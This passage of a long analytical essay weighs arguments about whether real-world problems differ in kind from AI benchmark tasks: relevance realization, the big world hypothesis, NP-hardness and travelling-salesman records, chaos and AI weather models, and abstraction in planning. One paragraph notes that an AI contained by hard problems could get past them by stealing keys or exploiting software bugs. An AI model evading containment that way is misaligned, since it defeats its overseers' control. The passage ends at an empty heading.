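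Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI agent's output depends entirely on its input, with no contribution from the history of its own internal organization. *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a language model has such a history in the gigabytes of weights it learned in training and the long text it is currently working from. This is a good answer if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean more than that. They think real agency depends on a body that maintains itself, and a model's weights don't maintain themselves.

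### Where the regress stops

If every choice of what is relevant needed an earlier choice of the same kind, people could never start thinking either. Something has to pick out the relevant features without deliberating about them. Jaeger and colleagues say that evolution did this for the bacterium, by trial and error over many generations. They describe the bacterium's response as an "evolved automatism" with very little flexibility.

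But if trial and error can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is not clear why it couldn't do so for a neural network, whose training adjusts its weights until it responds to the features that have mattered before. The regress shows that nobody can settle what is relevant by explicit reasoning alone, but whatever does settle it could still be a computation.

Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the network's target comes from outside, whereas survival is the bacterium's own goal. This difference is probably central to the argument, and they are plainly right in one respect, because a chatbot's survival doesn't depend on attending to the right things. But what is relevant depends on the goal, and it may not matter whose goal it is. An architect with no wish to live in a house can work out what the client needs from it. People who bring a problem to an AI system already care about the outcome.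 Where they haven't decided what they want, as in Rittel and Webber's planning disputes, a human planner has no settled goal either.

### Could a simulated bacterium do it?

If a bacterium can tell what is relevant, perhaps a detailed simulation of the bacterium could too. Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-producing systems and writes that researchers have long known this, citing John von Neumann's posthumous 1966 book. The argument that such imitations must remain incomplete comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He modeled the organization of a living cell and concluded that no computer model could capture everything the cell might do.

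Other researchers later simulated Rosen's own model. Jaeger and colleagues accept that result and agree with them that Rosen's claim about computability seems to miss the point, but say their own argument survives. In their view, a simulation only repeats steps of a calculation, while the parts of a cell physically build one another, and the real issue is whether anyone could describe an organism completely in formal terms. They also accept a large consequence of their argument, that some physical processes are not computable even though organisms obey the known laws of physics. Their counterexample to the view that all physical processes are computable is the organism itself, so anyone who doubts their argument about organisms will also doubt the counterexample.

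So the argument rules out only a perfect simulated bacterium, not a very good one. Roli and colleagues suggest that the imperfection may matter little. They compare Rosen's result to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They add that relevant statements of this sort are "exceedingly rare in practice" and that one can always extend the system to include a new one. If the comparison holds, an AI system might always be incomplete and still cope with nearly every problem that people give it.

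Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, made a similar objection to another book, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can model the human brain and mind perfectly. He said they had shown this to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not logically impossible, and had not ruled out other kinds of theory. Jaeger is more careful on that last point, limiting his conclusion to algorithms on present kinds of computer. He thinks a machine with real judgment might be possible with a radically different design that nobody yet knows how to build.

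### What should go wrong if the argument is right

In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026), Jaeger said there had been "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. He said his argument rests on how the machines are designed, not on empirical evidence. But he also made some claims that evidence could test, including that companies that replace employees with AI will find it has no judgment and that the models have lately been reaching a plateau.

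The results so far show little sign of the plateau, since the best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. The evidence on judgment is more mixed. In AM-Bench, agents seldom asked about rules they had no hint of, which fits Jaeger's view. But the harness affected how often they asked questions more than the model did, and METR's maintainers would have accepted more code from newer models than from older ones. If the obstacle were inherent in algorithms, a different harness or another year of training shouldn't make so much difference.

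Jaeger could call all of this better mimicry, but no particular failure follows from his argument unless he can say where mimicry must stop improving. Roli and colleagues grant that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation from a real agent by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They mainly reply that their account explains more about living things. If so, that is a reason to use the account in biology, but it doesn't help predict which jobs an AI system will fail at.

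The coconut example has the same difficulty. Roli and colleagues agree that an algorithm could find the solution if it had the information that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Language models learn many general facts like these from text written without this problem in mind. If a model proposed using the corner of the block, Roli and colleagues would presumably say that the idea was already implicit in what the model had learned and therefore not new. But a person who thinks of it has also learned about corners and coconuts, so by that standard the person has not discovered anything either.

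Mathematics is a better test because people can more easily agree on what counts as new. Roli and colleagues wrote that mathematical insight "is not algorithmic," and cited Andrew Wiles, who compared his search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, which usually takes new ideas as well as long calculations. In 2023 Jaeger himself listed intricate proofs with many steps, along with chess and Go, among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. The two statements are compatible if a proof is separate from the insight behind it, but an AI system that settles an open conjecture has to find both.

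### The big world hypothesis

Even if the world is too large to list, algorithms may still be able to deal with it. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis," from 2024, is that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed way of behaving, and should keep adjusting an approximate one instead. A taxi driver, for example, can't memorize the traffic on every street at every hour, but can keep a rough picture of the city and correct it throughout the day.

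Earlier formal versions of the big world hypothesis imposed a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory or energy use. Such a limit can look arbitrary, and someone can always ask what would happen if the agent were larger. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) avoids this problem by putting the agent inside its environment.

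Their environment is a kind of computer that can run any algorithm, and each part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. An agent is a finite region of this environment. At each moment it has internal state θ and receives input x. It then produces output y = π(x, θ) and moves to a new internal state θ′ = u(x, θ), where π and u are fixed rules. However large the agent is, its internal state is finite, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce.

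Next they needed a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting. They write K(b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence b, and K(b | a) for the length of the shortest one that does so when given another sequence a. An agent's "interactivity" is then

K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior).

An agent scores close to zero if it repeats one action forever, because its future is already simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score highly, an agent has to behave in complex ways that build on its experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity, so a larger agent can do better, but every finite agent has a limit.

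No program can compute K in general, so for experiments they replace it with prediction error. They compare two versions of the agent's predictor, one frozen in its present state and one that keeps learning, and the score is how much learning reduces the error. They then prove that an agent trying to maximize this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

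That last result is weaker than it sounds, because if the predictor stops learning, the two versions are identical and the score is zero by definition. The theorem therefore applies to agents whose goal is to keep learning. It doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as fixing a bug or planning a picnic, must keep learning to do it well. That conclusion requires also assuming the original hypothesis, that the world keeps presenting the agent with things it could not have stored.

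The experiment was also far from a real job. The agent observed only its own actions and had to make them complex but learnable. Networks with only linear layers continued to do this, and adding layers raised their scores considerably. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. This suggests that some standard networks are bad at learning indefinitely, at least with this training method. Better methods might remove that difficulty, but the limit from finite capacity would remain.

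An agent inside the Game of Life doesn't have the rules or a view of the whole grid, and it can't list what may happen to it any more than the picnic planner can. This is true even if, as Jaeger might say, the Game of Life is still a small world because its rules are fixed and anyone can write them down. He and his colleagues take that view even of infinite mathematical spaces. Everything in the Game of Life is computation, including the agent, so the inability to list every possibility doesn't by itself show that coping with them takes something other than computation.

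On this account, benchmark tasks and the world differ in degree, but the difference never disappears. More capacity gives a better approximation, but the agent still has to keep learning after it is deployed. This learning need not change its weights, because in the model anything the agent stores is part of its internal state, including notes in a file or the text of a long conversation. The theorems do not establish how far such memory can replace further training in current systems.

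## Limits set by computation and by chaos

Even a solver with a complete list of options and a perfect test of success can fail. The list may be too long to go through, as in chess, or the outcome may depend on details too fine for anyone to measure. Some writers argue that these limits prevent AI from getting far ahead of people on real-world problems, however high its benchmark scores.

### Why each extra stop matters so much

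In the traveling salesman problem, a courier has to find the shortest route that visits several addresses and returns to the depot. With five stops, including the depot, there are 12 possible round trips, if a loop and its reverse count as one. With n stops there are (n − 1)!/2, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. A computer that checked a billion round trips per second would need 44 seconds for 15 stops, nearly two years for 20 and almost ten million years for 25.

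A method from the 1960s is faster than comparing every trip because it reuses partial results. For each group of stops, and each stop in it where the courier could finish, it stores only the shortest route through the group. This takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n stops. At a billion steps per second, 25 stops take about 20 seconds and 40 stops take 20 days, but 60 stops take some 130,000 years. The work grows exponentially, slightly more than doubling with each added stop. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about 49 stops in the time this one takes for 40.

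Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked efficiently, given the right evidence. For example, anyone can check whether a proposed route is under 100 kilometers by adding up its distances. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would provide an efficient method for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most experts believe there is none.

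Satisfiability, or SAT, is another NP-hard problem. The solver gets a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and has to find values that meet all of them, or show that no such values exist. Programmers can translate many scheduling, planning and software-checking problems into this form.

### From steep problems to a weak AI

*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post from around 2014 by the science fiction writer Ramez Naam, argues that most interesting real-world problems become harder much faster than they become larger. One of his examples is chemistry. Modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible beyond a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations scale as N², so doubling the size of the molecule quadruples the work.

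He then supposed that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could make a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next would be 19% better, and the gains would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. The square root of 2 is about 1.41, and the square root of that is about 1.19. Continuing the series forever and multiplying the roots together gives 2.

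Naam was writing about AI that improves itself. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, turned this into a general argument about what AI can achieve, with these premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
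5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

If these premises were true, even very capable AI would change little. Gwern agrees that the argument is valid but thinks each of the first five premises is doubtful or false. The most important reply, to the first premise, is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. It implies that no known method is efficient on every instance of a problem, but it doesn't determine how often the difficult instances come up.

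### A walk to 81,998 bars

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports the largest traveling salesman problem on real roads that anyone has solved exactly. The number of possible round trips is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The shortest takes about 178 days, and the team proved that no other order would cut the estimated walking time by even a second. The record in 1954 was 49 cities, according to the university. *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, also from the University of Waterloo, describes a slightly larger problem from chip design that a program solved in 2005 and 2006.

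The solver begins the proof with an easier problem instead of comparing the routes one by one. In this problem, it may use any fraction of a link between two bars, from 0 to 1, but the fractions at each bar must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. A computer can find the shortest solution to this problem, and no real route can be shorter, because every real route also meets these conditions.

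The shortest solution may not be a single route. If there are three bars in one town and three in another, it will be two separate triangles. The solver therefore adds a rule that the links between any group of bars and the rest must add up to at least two, which forces travel between the towns and raises the minimum length. Many further rules raise it again. When they stop helping, the solver picks a link and splits the problem into routes that use it and routes that don't. If the minimum length for either set is longer than the best route found so far, the solver can discard that set.

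Finding the shortest route was much easier than proving that it was the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* says that Keld Helsgaun, who specializes in finding good routes quickly, found a good route within an hour of receiving the data. It was 0.09% longer than the shortest, or less than four hours on a walk of 178 days. He found the shortest the next day. The whole project, including the proof, took three months and used 44 years of computer time across many processors. The walking times are software estimates and contain errors, so a real courier would have little reason to keep searching after the first hour.

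Approximate solutions exist for much larger problems. Gwern reports that a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, found by 2007, was within 0.0474% of the shortest length. A lecture notice from the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group mentions routes through more than 100 million stars.

The number of stops is also a poor guide to difficulty, as the University of Waterloo's figures for its five largest road problems show:

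| Problem | Solved | Stops | Subproblems searched | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 2016 | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| UK pubs | 2018 | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 2021 | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| Japanese stores | 2024 | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| Korean bars | 2025 | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean problem had twice as many stops as the Japanese one but took about the same computer time. The team had changed its strategy to put more effort into each subproblem and search far fewer of them. It doesn't know whether the new strategy is generally better or just happened to work well on this example, because it can't run enough repetitions to find out.

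### Where the difficulty comes from

Road maps have structure that helps a solver. A good route almost always goes from a bar to another one nearby, so the solver can rule out most of the 3.4 billion possible links early. Practical SAT problems often have helpful structure too. Once a solver guesses one value, the conditions may force thousands of others. Gwern quotes results from 2012 in which a solver took 14.5 seconds to finish a satellite-planning problem with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions, and never had to take back a guess.

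By contrast, the same kind of program can fail on a tiny problem. Suppose 21 pigeons have to fit into 20 holes, with at most one in each, which even a child can see is impossible. Written as a SAT problem, it has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the step-by-step reasoning behind most SAT solvers needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The solver doesn't count the pigeons and holes, so it has to rule out the arrangements group by group. As with the dominoes on the cut checkerboard, the problem becomes easy once someone introduces the right idea, which here is to count.

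Cryptographers need problems that are hard in the typical case, and they can choose the instances. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. NP-hardness alone is not enough for cryptography, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in nearly all other cases.

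The investment firm Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* proposes using hard problems to contain AI, because they limit what any solver can compute, however clever it is. But an AI can sometimes reach its goal without solving them. Gwern points to Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency, which intercepted computers in the mail, stole keys and exploited software bugs, none of which required solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

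An opponent can also turn a typical case into a worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting method, usually needs about n × log n steps to sort n items, or roughly 20 million steps for a million items. An attacker who knows how the program works can send a list in an order that raises this to about n² steps, or a trillion. The programmer can defend against this by making some of the program's choices random. Competitors, thieves and tax evaders study the systems they face in a similar way, so good performance on ordinary cases may not last once someone has a reason to look for the bad ones.

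Changing the problem is often the best way around a computational limit. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker until someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor. Researchers made progress on protein folding, another of Naam's examples, by predicting the final shape without simulating every step of the folding. This is not always possible. A chemist who needs more accuracy than a quick approximation gives may have to use a method whose computing time grows much faster with the number of electrons.

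### How far ahead could an AI get?

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code. Gwern argues that these can let one agent solve much larger problems than another. The size of the advantage depends on how steeply difficulty rises with problem size. With a thousand times the computing power, an agent can handle an N² problem about 32 times larger, but it can add only about nine stops to the courier's route if it uses the exact method. Naam is therefore right that enormous resources achieve little on a truly exponential problem. Gwern's reply holds only if agents can usually avoid the exponential part by accepting an approximate answer or using special structure in the problem.

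Naam's limit on self-improvement also depends on each generation of AI working with a fixed amount of computing, an assumption Gwern rejects. Suppose instead that reaching intelligence I takes a total effort of I², and that an AI keeps working at a rate equal to its current intelligence. Then d(I²)/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = 1/2, so intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no ceiling. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, reaches a similar result by assuming that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm. Both calculations support Naam's doubts about a sudden takeoff, but neither implies that AI will stop improving near the human level.

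Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with a leading chess program from 2016. Based on their ratings, the program would have about a 94% chance of winning a single game, if draws are ignored, and about a 99.8% chance of winning a match of five. A shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes may gain a lot if its profit margin is only a few percent. A company can also copy a successful AI system onto as many computers as it can afford, which it can't do with a successful employee.

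All of these limits apply to people too. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that a proof of P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no efficient solution, would plausibly restrict brains as well as computers. NP-hardness may limit everyone, but it doesn't show how close people are to that limit. An AI would need only better rules of thumb than ours to outperform us, and it could also run the Waterloo team's software.

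Computational hardness also does little to separate real problems from benchmark tasks. Route puzzles and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems have exact rules and suit automatic grading, so some of the hardest known problems would make ordinary benchmark items. A messy real problem may be computationally easier because a good-enough answer will do.

People often can't know beforehand whether a shortcut exists. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) gives chess as an example. A network with 270 million parameters learned from a chess engine's judgments to play fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but it remained weaker than the engine. A shortcut that replaces search entirely might still exist, and people may have to keep trying to build one to find out.

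### Errors that double

A calculation can also be easy and still give the wrong answer, because nobody knows the starting point exactly. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes, since the gap between them grows exponentially. If an initial error e₀ doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e₀ × 2^(t/d).

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.5°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 4°C. That takes three doublings, so the forecast is useful for six days. Each halving of the initial error adds only two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would therefore add about 20 days, and a 30-day forecast would need an initial error of about 0.0001°C. More computing power helps if the calculation is crude, but it can't replace missing measurements.

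Errors can grow much faster in other systems. In rfarell's example, an error in the angle of a billiard ball grows tenfold at each collision, so even an initial error of one part in 10¹⁰⁰ spoils the prediction after about a hundred collisions. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of people standing near the table would make ideal billiard balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) found that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk in 12 bounces.

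Heninger concluded that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that such arguments apply equally to people, who still achieve a great deal in a chaotic world. Good pinball players, for example, catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* wrote that control usually works this way.

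Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say which disk a pinball will hit after 20 bounces, but a patient observer could learn how often it hits each one. *The Power of Intelligence* makes this point about simple chaotic systems in general. For the same reason, people can plan for a wet winter without knowing which days it will rain.

### What AI has done for weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much AI can gain in a chaotic system. Nobody designed the problem to be solvable, but every forecast can be scored automatically once the day arrives. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate what happens in each. Machine-learning models learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another.

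In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model could produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In December 2024 the company published GenCast, which generates many possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead to show how likely each kind of weather is. It beat the European Centre's equivalent forecast on 97% of measures. In February 2025 the Centre began running its own machine-learning model alongside the physics-based one.

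The gains in range have been smaller. FuXi, a 2023 model from Fudan University, gave useful forecasts of pressure patterns about five kilometers up for 10.5 days, compared with 9.25 for the European Centre's physics-based forecast. If errors double every two days, the extra 1.25 days are equivalent to reducing the error by about a third. The gain for temperatures near the ground was larger, from 10 days to 14.5. However, models of this type tend to blur their long-range forecasts, which can raise their scores without adding information about a particular storm.

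Researchers have long put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why there might be a firm limit. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, double much faster than errors in large ones, so each finer level of measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement added two days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach four days.

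In 2025 Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week figure. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had happened afterward. This reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But forecasters can't make these adjustments in advance, because they require knowing the later weather. When the researchers gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. Much of the correction had therefore probably made up for GraphCast's own faults.

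The machine-learning models may also be too stable to show the true limit of forecasting. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models. Better measurements may well extend forecasts past two weeks, but a model that underestimates this growth can't be used to determine how far.

AI has made forecasts better, and with much less computation, but it hasn't removed the limit set by chaos. More of the same methods can't overcome that limit, so it meets one requirement for a difference in kind. But forecasts can be graded automatically, and human forecasters face the same limit, so it doesn't separate benchmark tasks from real problems or machines from people.

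### Does planning ahead stop paying?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman extended this reasoning from weather to business and politics. They argued that superior intelligence helps less as the time horizon gets longer, because noise eventually makes sophisticated predictions no better than simple rules of thumb. They expected AI to have a large advantage over people in engineering, where others can evaluate a finished design, but didn't expect an AI chief executive to dominate a human one who had AI engineers and advisers.

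The temperature example illustrates their argument. One forecaster starts with an error of 0.5°C and another with an error of 0.05°C. Both forecasts are useful for the next day and useless a month ahead. The better forecaster's advantage matters most between day 6, when the first forecast fails, and about day 13, when the second does.

Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about the value of intelligence in long-term planning, because companies also choose executives for experience, persuasiveness and connections. Few people are exceptional at everything, so the average executive's score could be moderate even if more intelligence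 always helped. The data also don't cover abilities beyond the human range.

Some problems have a long horizon but little noise. A commenter on the essay objected that science depends on long-term programs, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof. Nobody knew early on whether the plan would work, but the mathematics didn't change while mathematicians worked on it. Chaos is therefore no reason to expect AI's advantage to fade in research like this, even if it takes years.

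Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI is hard to train on long tasks if it gets a reward only at the end. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI will avoid them all in 37% of 100-step attempts but only 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts, so on the longer task it would almost never get a reward to learn from. This argument is about one training method, and Barak and Edelman themselves expected developers to train systems on short objectives and then use them for longer work. Today's agents can complete some tasks that take people several hours, so a long task need not require equally long training attempts.

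The most important reply is that a planner can act, look at the result and correct course. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on a hand will fall ten seconds from now, but a person can keep it upright with many small movements. Gwern quotes a saying that Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. In the temperature example, reducing the error to 0.5°C every day would keep it below about 0.7°C indefinitely. An AI that notices problems sooner and responds faster could therefore do much better than a person over many years, even if neither could predict more than a week ahead.

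A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that good plans don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a farmer who can't forecast next summer's rain can still build a reservoir. More intelligence may help a planner find options like this that work in many possible futures. Barak and Edelman's argument is more convincing against strategies that depend on a long sequence of correct guesses, which they compare to three-dimensional chess.

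People react to predictions. As rfarell points out, a forecast can affect the market but not the weather. Their reactions can make prediction harder, but they can also give a planner more control. A company that wants to know how customers will respond to a product can launch it in one city, change it and try again.

Correction works only when there is something to adjust and time to adjust it. Von Neumann hoped to control the weather, but nobody has found a practical way to steer a storm. In Rittel and Webber's freeway example, a city can easily decide to build the road but can't undo its effects. Feedback is little help to a planner who must make one irreversible choice in an unpredictable setting. Barak and Edelman are probably right that greater intelligence adds less in such cases, though it might help the planner avoid the commitment.

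## How abstraction makes a problem smaller

A courier company that accepts a nearly shortest route has replaced a hard problem with an easier one. People who think that real problems differ from benchmark tasks only in degree expect most problems to have an easier replacement like this. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, have spent decades working out how much effort abstraction saves and why it sometimes saves none.

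### A robot, some boxes and some doors

*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) discusses a robot that carries boxes between rooms and may have to open doors on the way. Planning such a job by abstraction takes four steps.

1. Choose what to drop. The planner deletes every fact about whether a door is open or closed.
2. Solve the reduced problem. Without doors, the planner only has to find a sequence of rooms that leads from the box to its destination.
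3. Refine the solution. The planner puts the doors back. The robot can't go through a closed door, so the route now has gaps, and the planner fills each gap with a small plan, such as opening the door.
4. Repair what doesn't fit. If one door is locked and the robot has no key, nothing will fill that gap, and the planner has to look for another sequence of rooms.

Whether a planner can treat doors as a detail depends on the goal. A robot that is moving boxes can open doors as it comes to them. If its goal is to close a particular door, it may need to plan a route to that door, so the planner can't leave doors until later. Knoblock therefore wrote a program, ALPINE, that selects which details to drop for each problem.

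Some solvers use the reduced solution only to estimate how far they are from the goal, rather than refining it. In *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson treat this as the other main use of abstraction. The Waterloo team used routes made of fractions of links for a similar purpose.

### The search arithmetic

Suppose a solver has b options at each step and the solution takes d steps. To search every sequence, the solver must check about bᵈ of them. If k evenly spaced subgoals divide the work, the last of them being the goal itself, the solver searches k stretches of d/k steps each and checks about k × b^(d/k) sequences in total.

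With 10 options at each of 12 steps, a full search covers 10¹² sequences, or a trillion. Dividing the problem into four subgoals of three steps each reduces that to 4 × 10³, or 4,000. A computer that tried a million sequences per second would need more than 11 days for the full search and 0.004 seconds for the divided one.

The formula leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. With 12 subgoals it gives only 120, but a list of 12 subgoals, one for each step, is already the solution. If the solver finds its four subgoals by searching a reduced problem with four steps and 10 options at each, that search adds at most 10,000 to the total, which is still tiny compared with a trillion.

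A solver can also use several levels of abstraction. Knoblock showed in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* that this can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. For example, if each step at one level becomes three at the next, four rounds of refinement turn a single step into an 81-step solution. The solver fills 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 gaps and searches 10³ sequences for each, or 40,000 in total. A full search would cover 10⁸¹ sequences. Richard Korf had earlier found an exponential reduction in search for a different kind of abstraction, in which the solver stores useful sequences of moves and treats each one as a single move.

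These savings require that the gaps be about equally large, that the solver be able to fill each one without disturbing the others, and that it never have to abandon an abstract plan. Knoblock acknowledged in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* that these conditions are hard to guarantee in general.

### How the saving disappears

Suppose instead that the solver can fill each of the four gaps only with probability p, and that after any failure it starts again with a new plan. Let Eᵢ be the average number of gaps it attempts before it fills i in a row. It first has to fill i − 1 in a row and then attempt one more, and with probability 1 − p it has to start over. So Eᵢ = (Eᵢ₋₁ + 1)/p, and four gaps take 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ + 1/p⁴ attempts on average. At 1,000 per attempt, the expected cost is

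1000 × (1 − p⁴) / ((1 − p) × p⁴).

| Chance of filling each gap | Cost if a failure restarts the plan | Cost if the solver retries only the failed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 5,200 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 11 million | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 billion | 400,000 |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that new plans take no effort and never run out, and that the solver always makes all 1,000 attempts at a gap before giving up on it. Under these assumptions, abstraction takes fewer attempts than the full search until p falls below about 0.6%, even if each failure forces the solver to start over. The last column shows how much a solver gains if it can keep the work it has finished.

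The order of the work matters too. If three gaps are certain to succeed and one has a 10% chance, attempting the doubtful one first takes 13,000 units of work on average, while leaving it until last takes 40,000. Bacchus and Yang reached a similar conclusion about plans with many levels in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. Such plans usually work better if the chance of success rises as the solver adds detail, because the plans that fail then fail early.

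In Bacchus and Yang's own model, every plan has B possible refinements at the next level, the solver can take each one further with probability p, and at least one path leads to a full solution. If p is below 1/B, bad plans tend to fail within a level or two and waste little effort. If p is close to 1, there are few bad plans. The search takes the most work when p is in between, because many bad plans survive several levels before they fail. In practice B is usually large, so p is rarely below 1/B. In their experiments with two planning programs, abstraction made the search more efficient only when the programs could refine most of the abstract plans, and it sometimes made the search slower.

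Gaps that affect each other enlarge the search even more, because the solver has to search them together. If two of the four gaps interact, they form one six-step search with 10⁶ possibilities, and the total rises from 4,000 to about a million. If three interact, the total is about a billion, and if all four do, it returns to a trillion. Bacchus and Yang concluded that the most important thing about an abstraction is whether it breaks the problem into smaller, independent parts.

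### Why some problems come apart

*Complex systems* (2011) explains that Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect each other only a little compared with the workings of the whole. In such a problem, filling one gap rarely spoils another, so p stays high. Goel's architect seems to have relied on this when he connected only a small share of the modules in his post office.

Simon also had an argument for why such systems should be common. The course notes *Chapter 8* outline his story of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus loses his unfinished watch and has to start over. Hora builds each watch in 111 stable subassemblies of ten pieces, so he loses only the one he is working on. By the restart formula, if there is a 1% chance of a call at every step, Hora needs about 1,170 steps per watch on average, while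 Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Simon drew a parallel with evolution, in which complex things arise much faster if they can form from stable parts.

That is a good reason to expect near-decomposability in organisms and machines, but a weaker reason to expect it in the problems people still have, because they may already have solved most of the problems that divide easily into separate parts. Social problems can also have connections across the obvious boundaries. One example in *Complex systems* is a business lobby that influences both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy. A planner who deals with the government and the healthcare system separately could miss that link.

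How far a problem can be split into parts also depends on how someone describes it. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to put the pieces in place one after another, but every method known at the time had to disturb pieces that were already in place. Korf had a program search for macro-operators, fixed sequences of turns that may disturb the finished pieces but leave them in place at the end. On the same cube, a solver that chooses among macros instead of single turns can finish the pieces in order without undoing its earlier work.

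Benchmarks may make abstraction look more effective than it is on real-world problems. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, discuss a simple search procedure that needs little computation to solve many standard planning tasks when the goal is a single fact. The computation grows exponentially with the problem's "width", roughly the number of facts that the solver must consider together, and these tasks have small widths. Bonet and Geffner write that nobody had a good explanation for why so many benchmarks share this property, and they look for one in the structure of the tasks. Another possible reason is that people tend to write test problems whose parts separate neatly. If so, a planner's benchmark results would be weak evidence of how it would perform on problems whose parts interact strongly.

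Problems differ only in degree in how strongly their parts interact, since most have some interaction. But stronger interaction changes the exponent in the amount of computation needed, so a modest increase can make a problem too hard for a solver that previously worked well. More computing power won't fix this, though a better way of dividing the problem might.

### A hierarchy that doubles the work at every level

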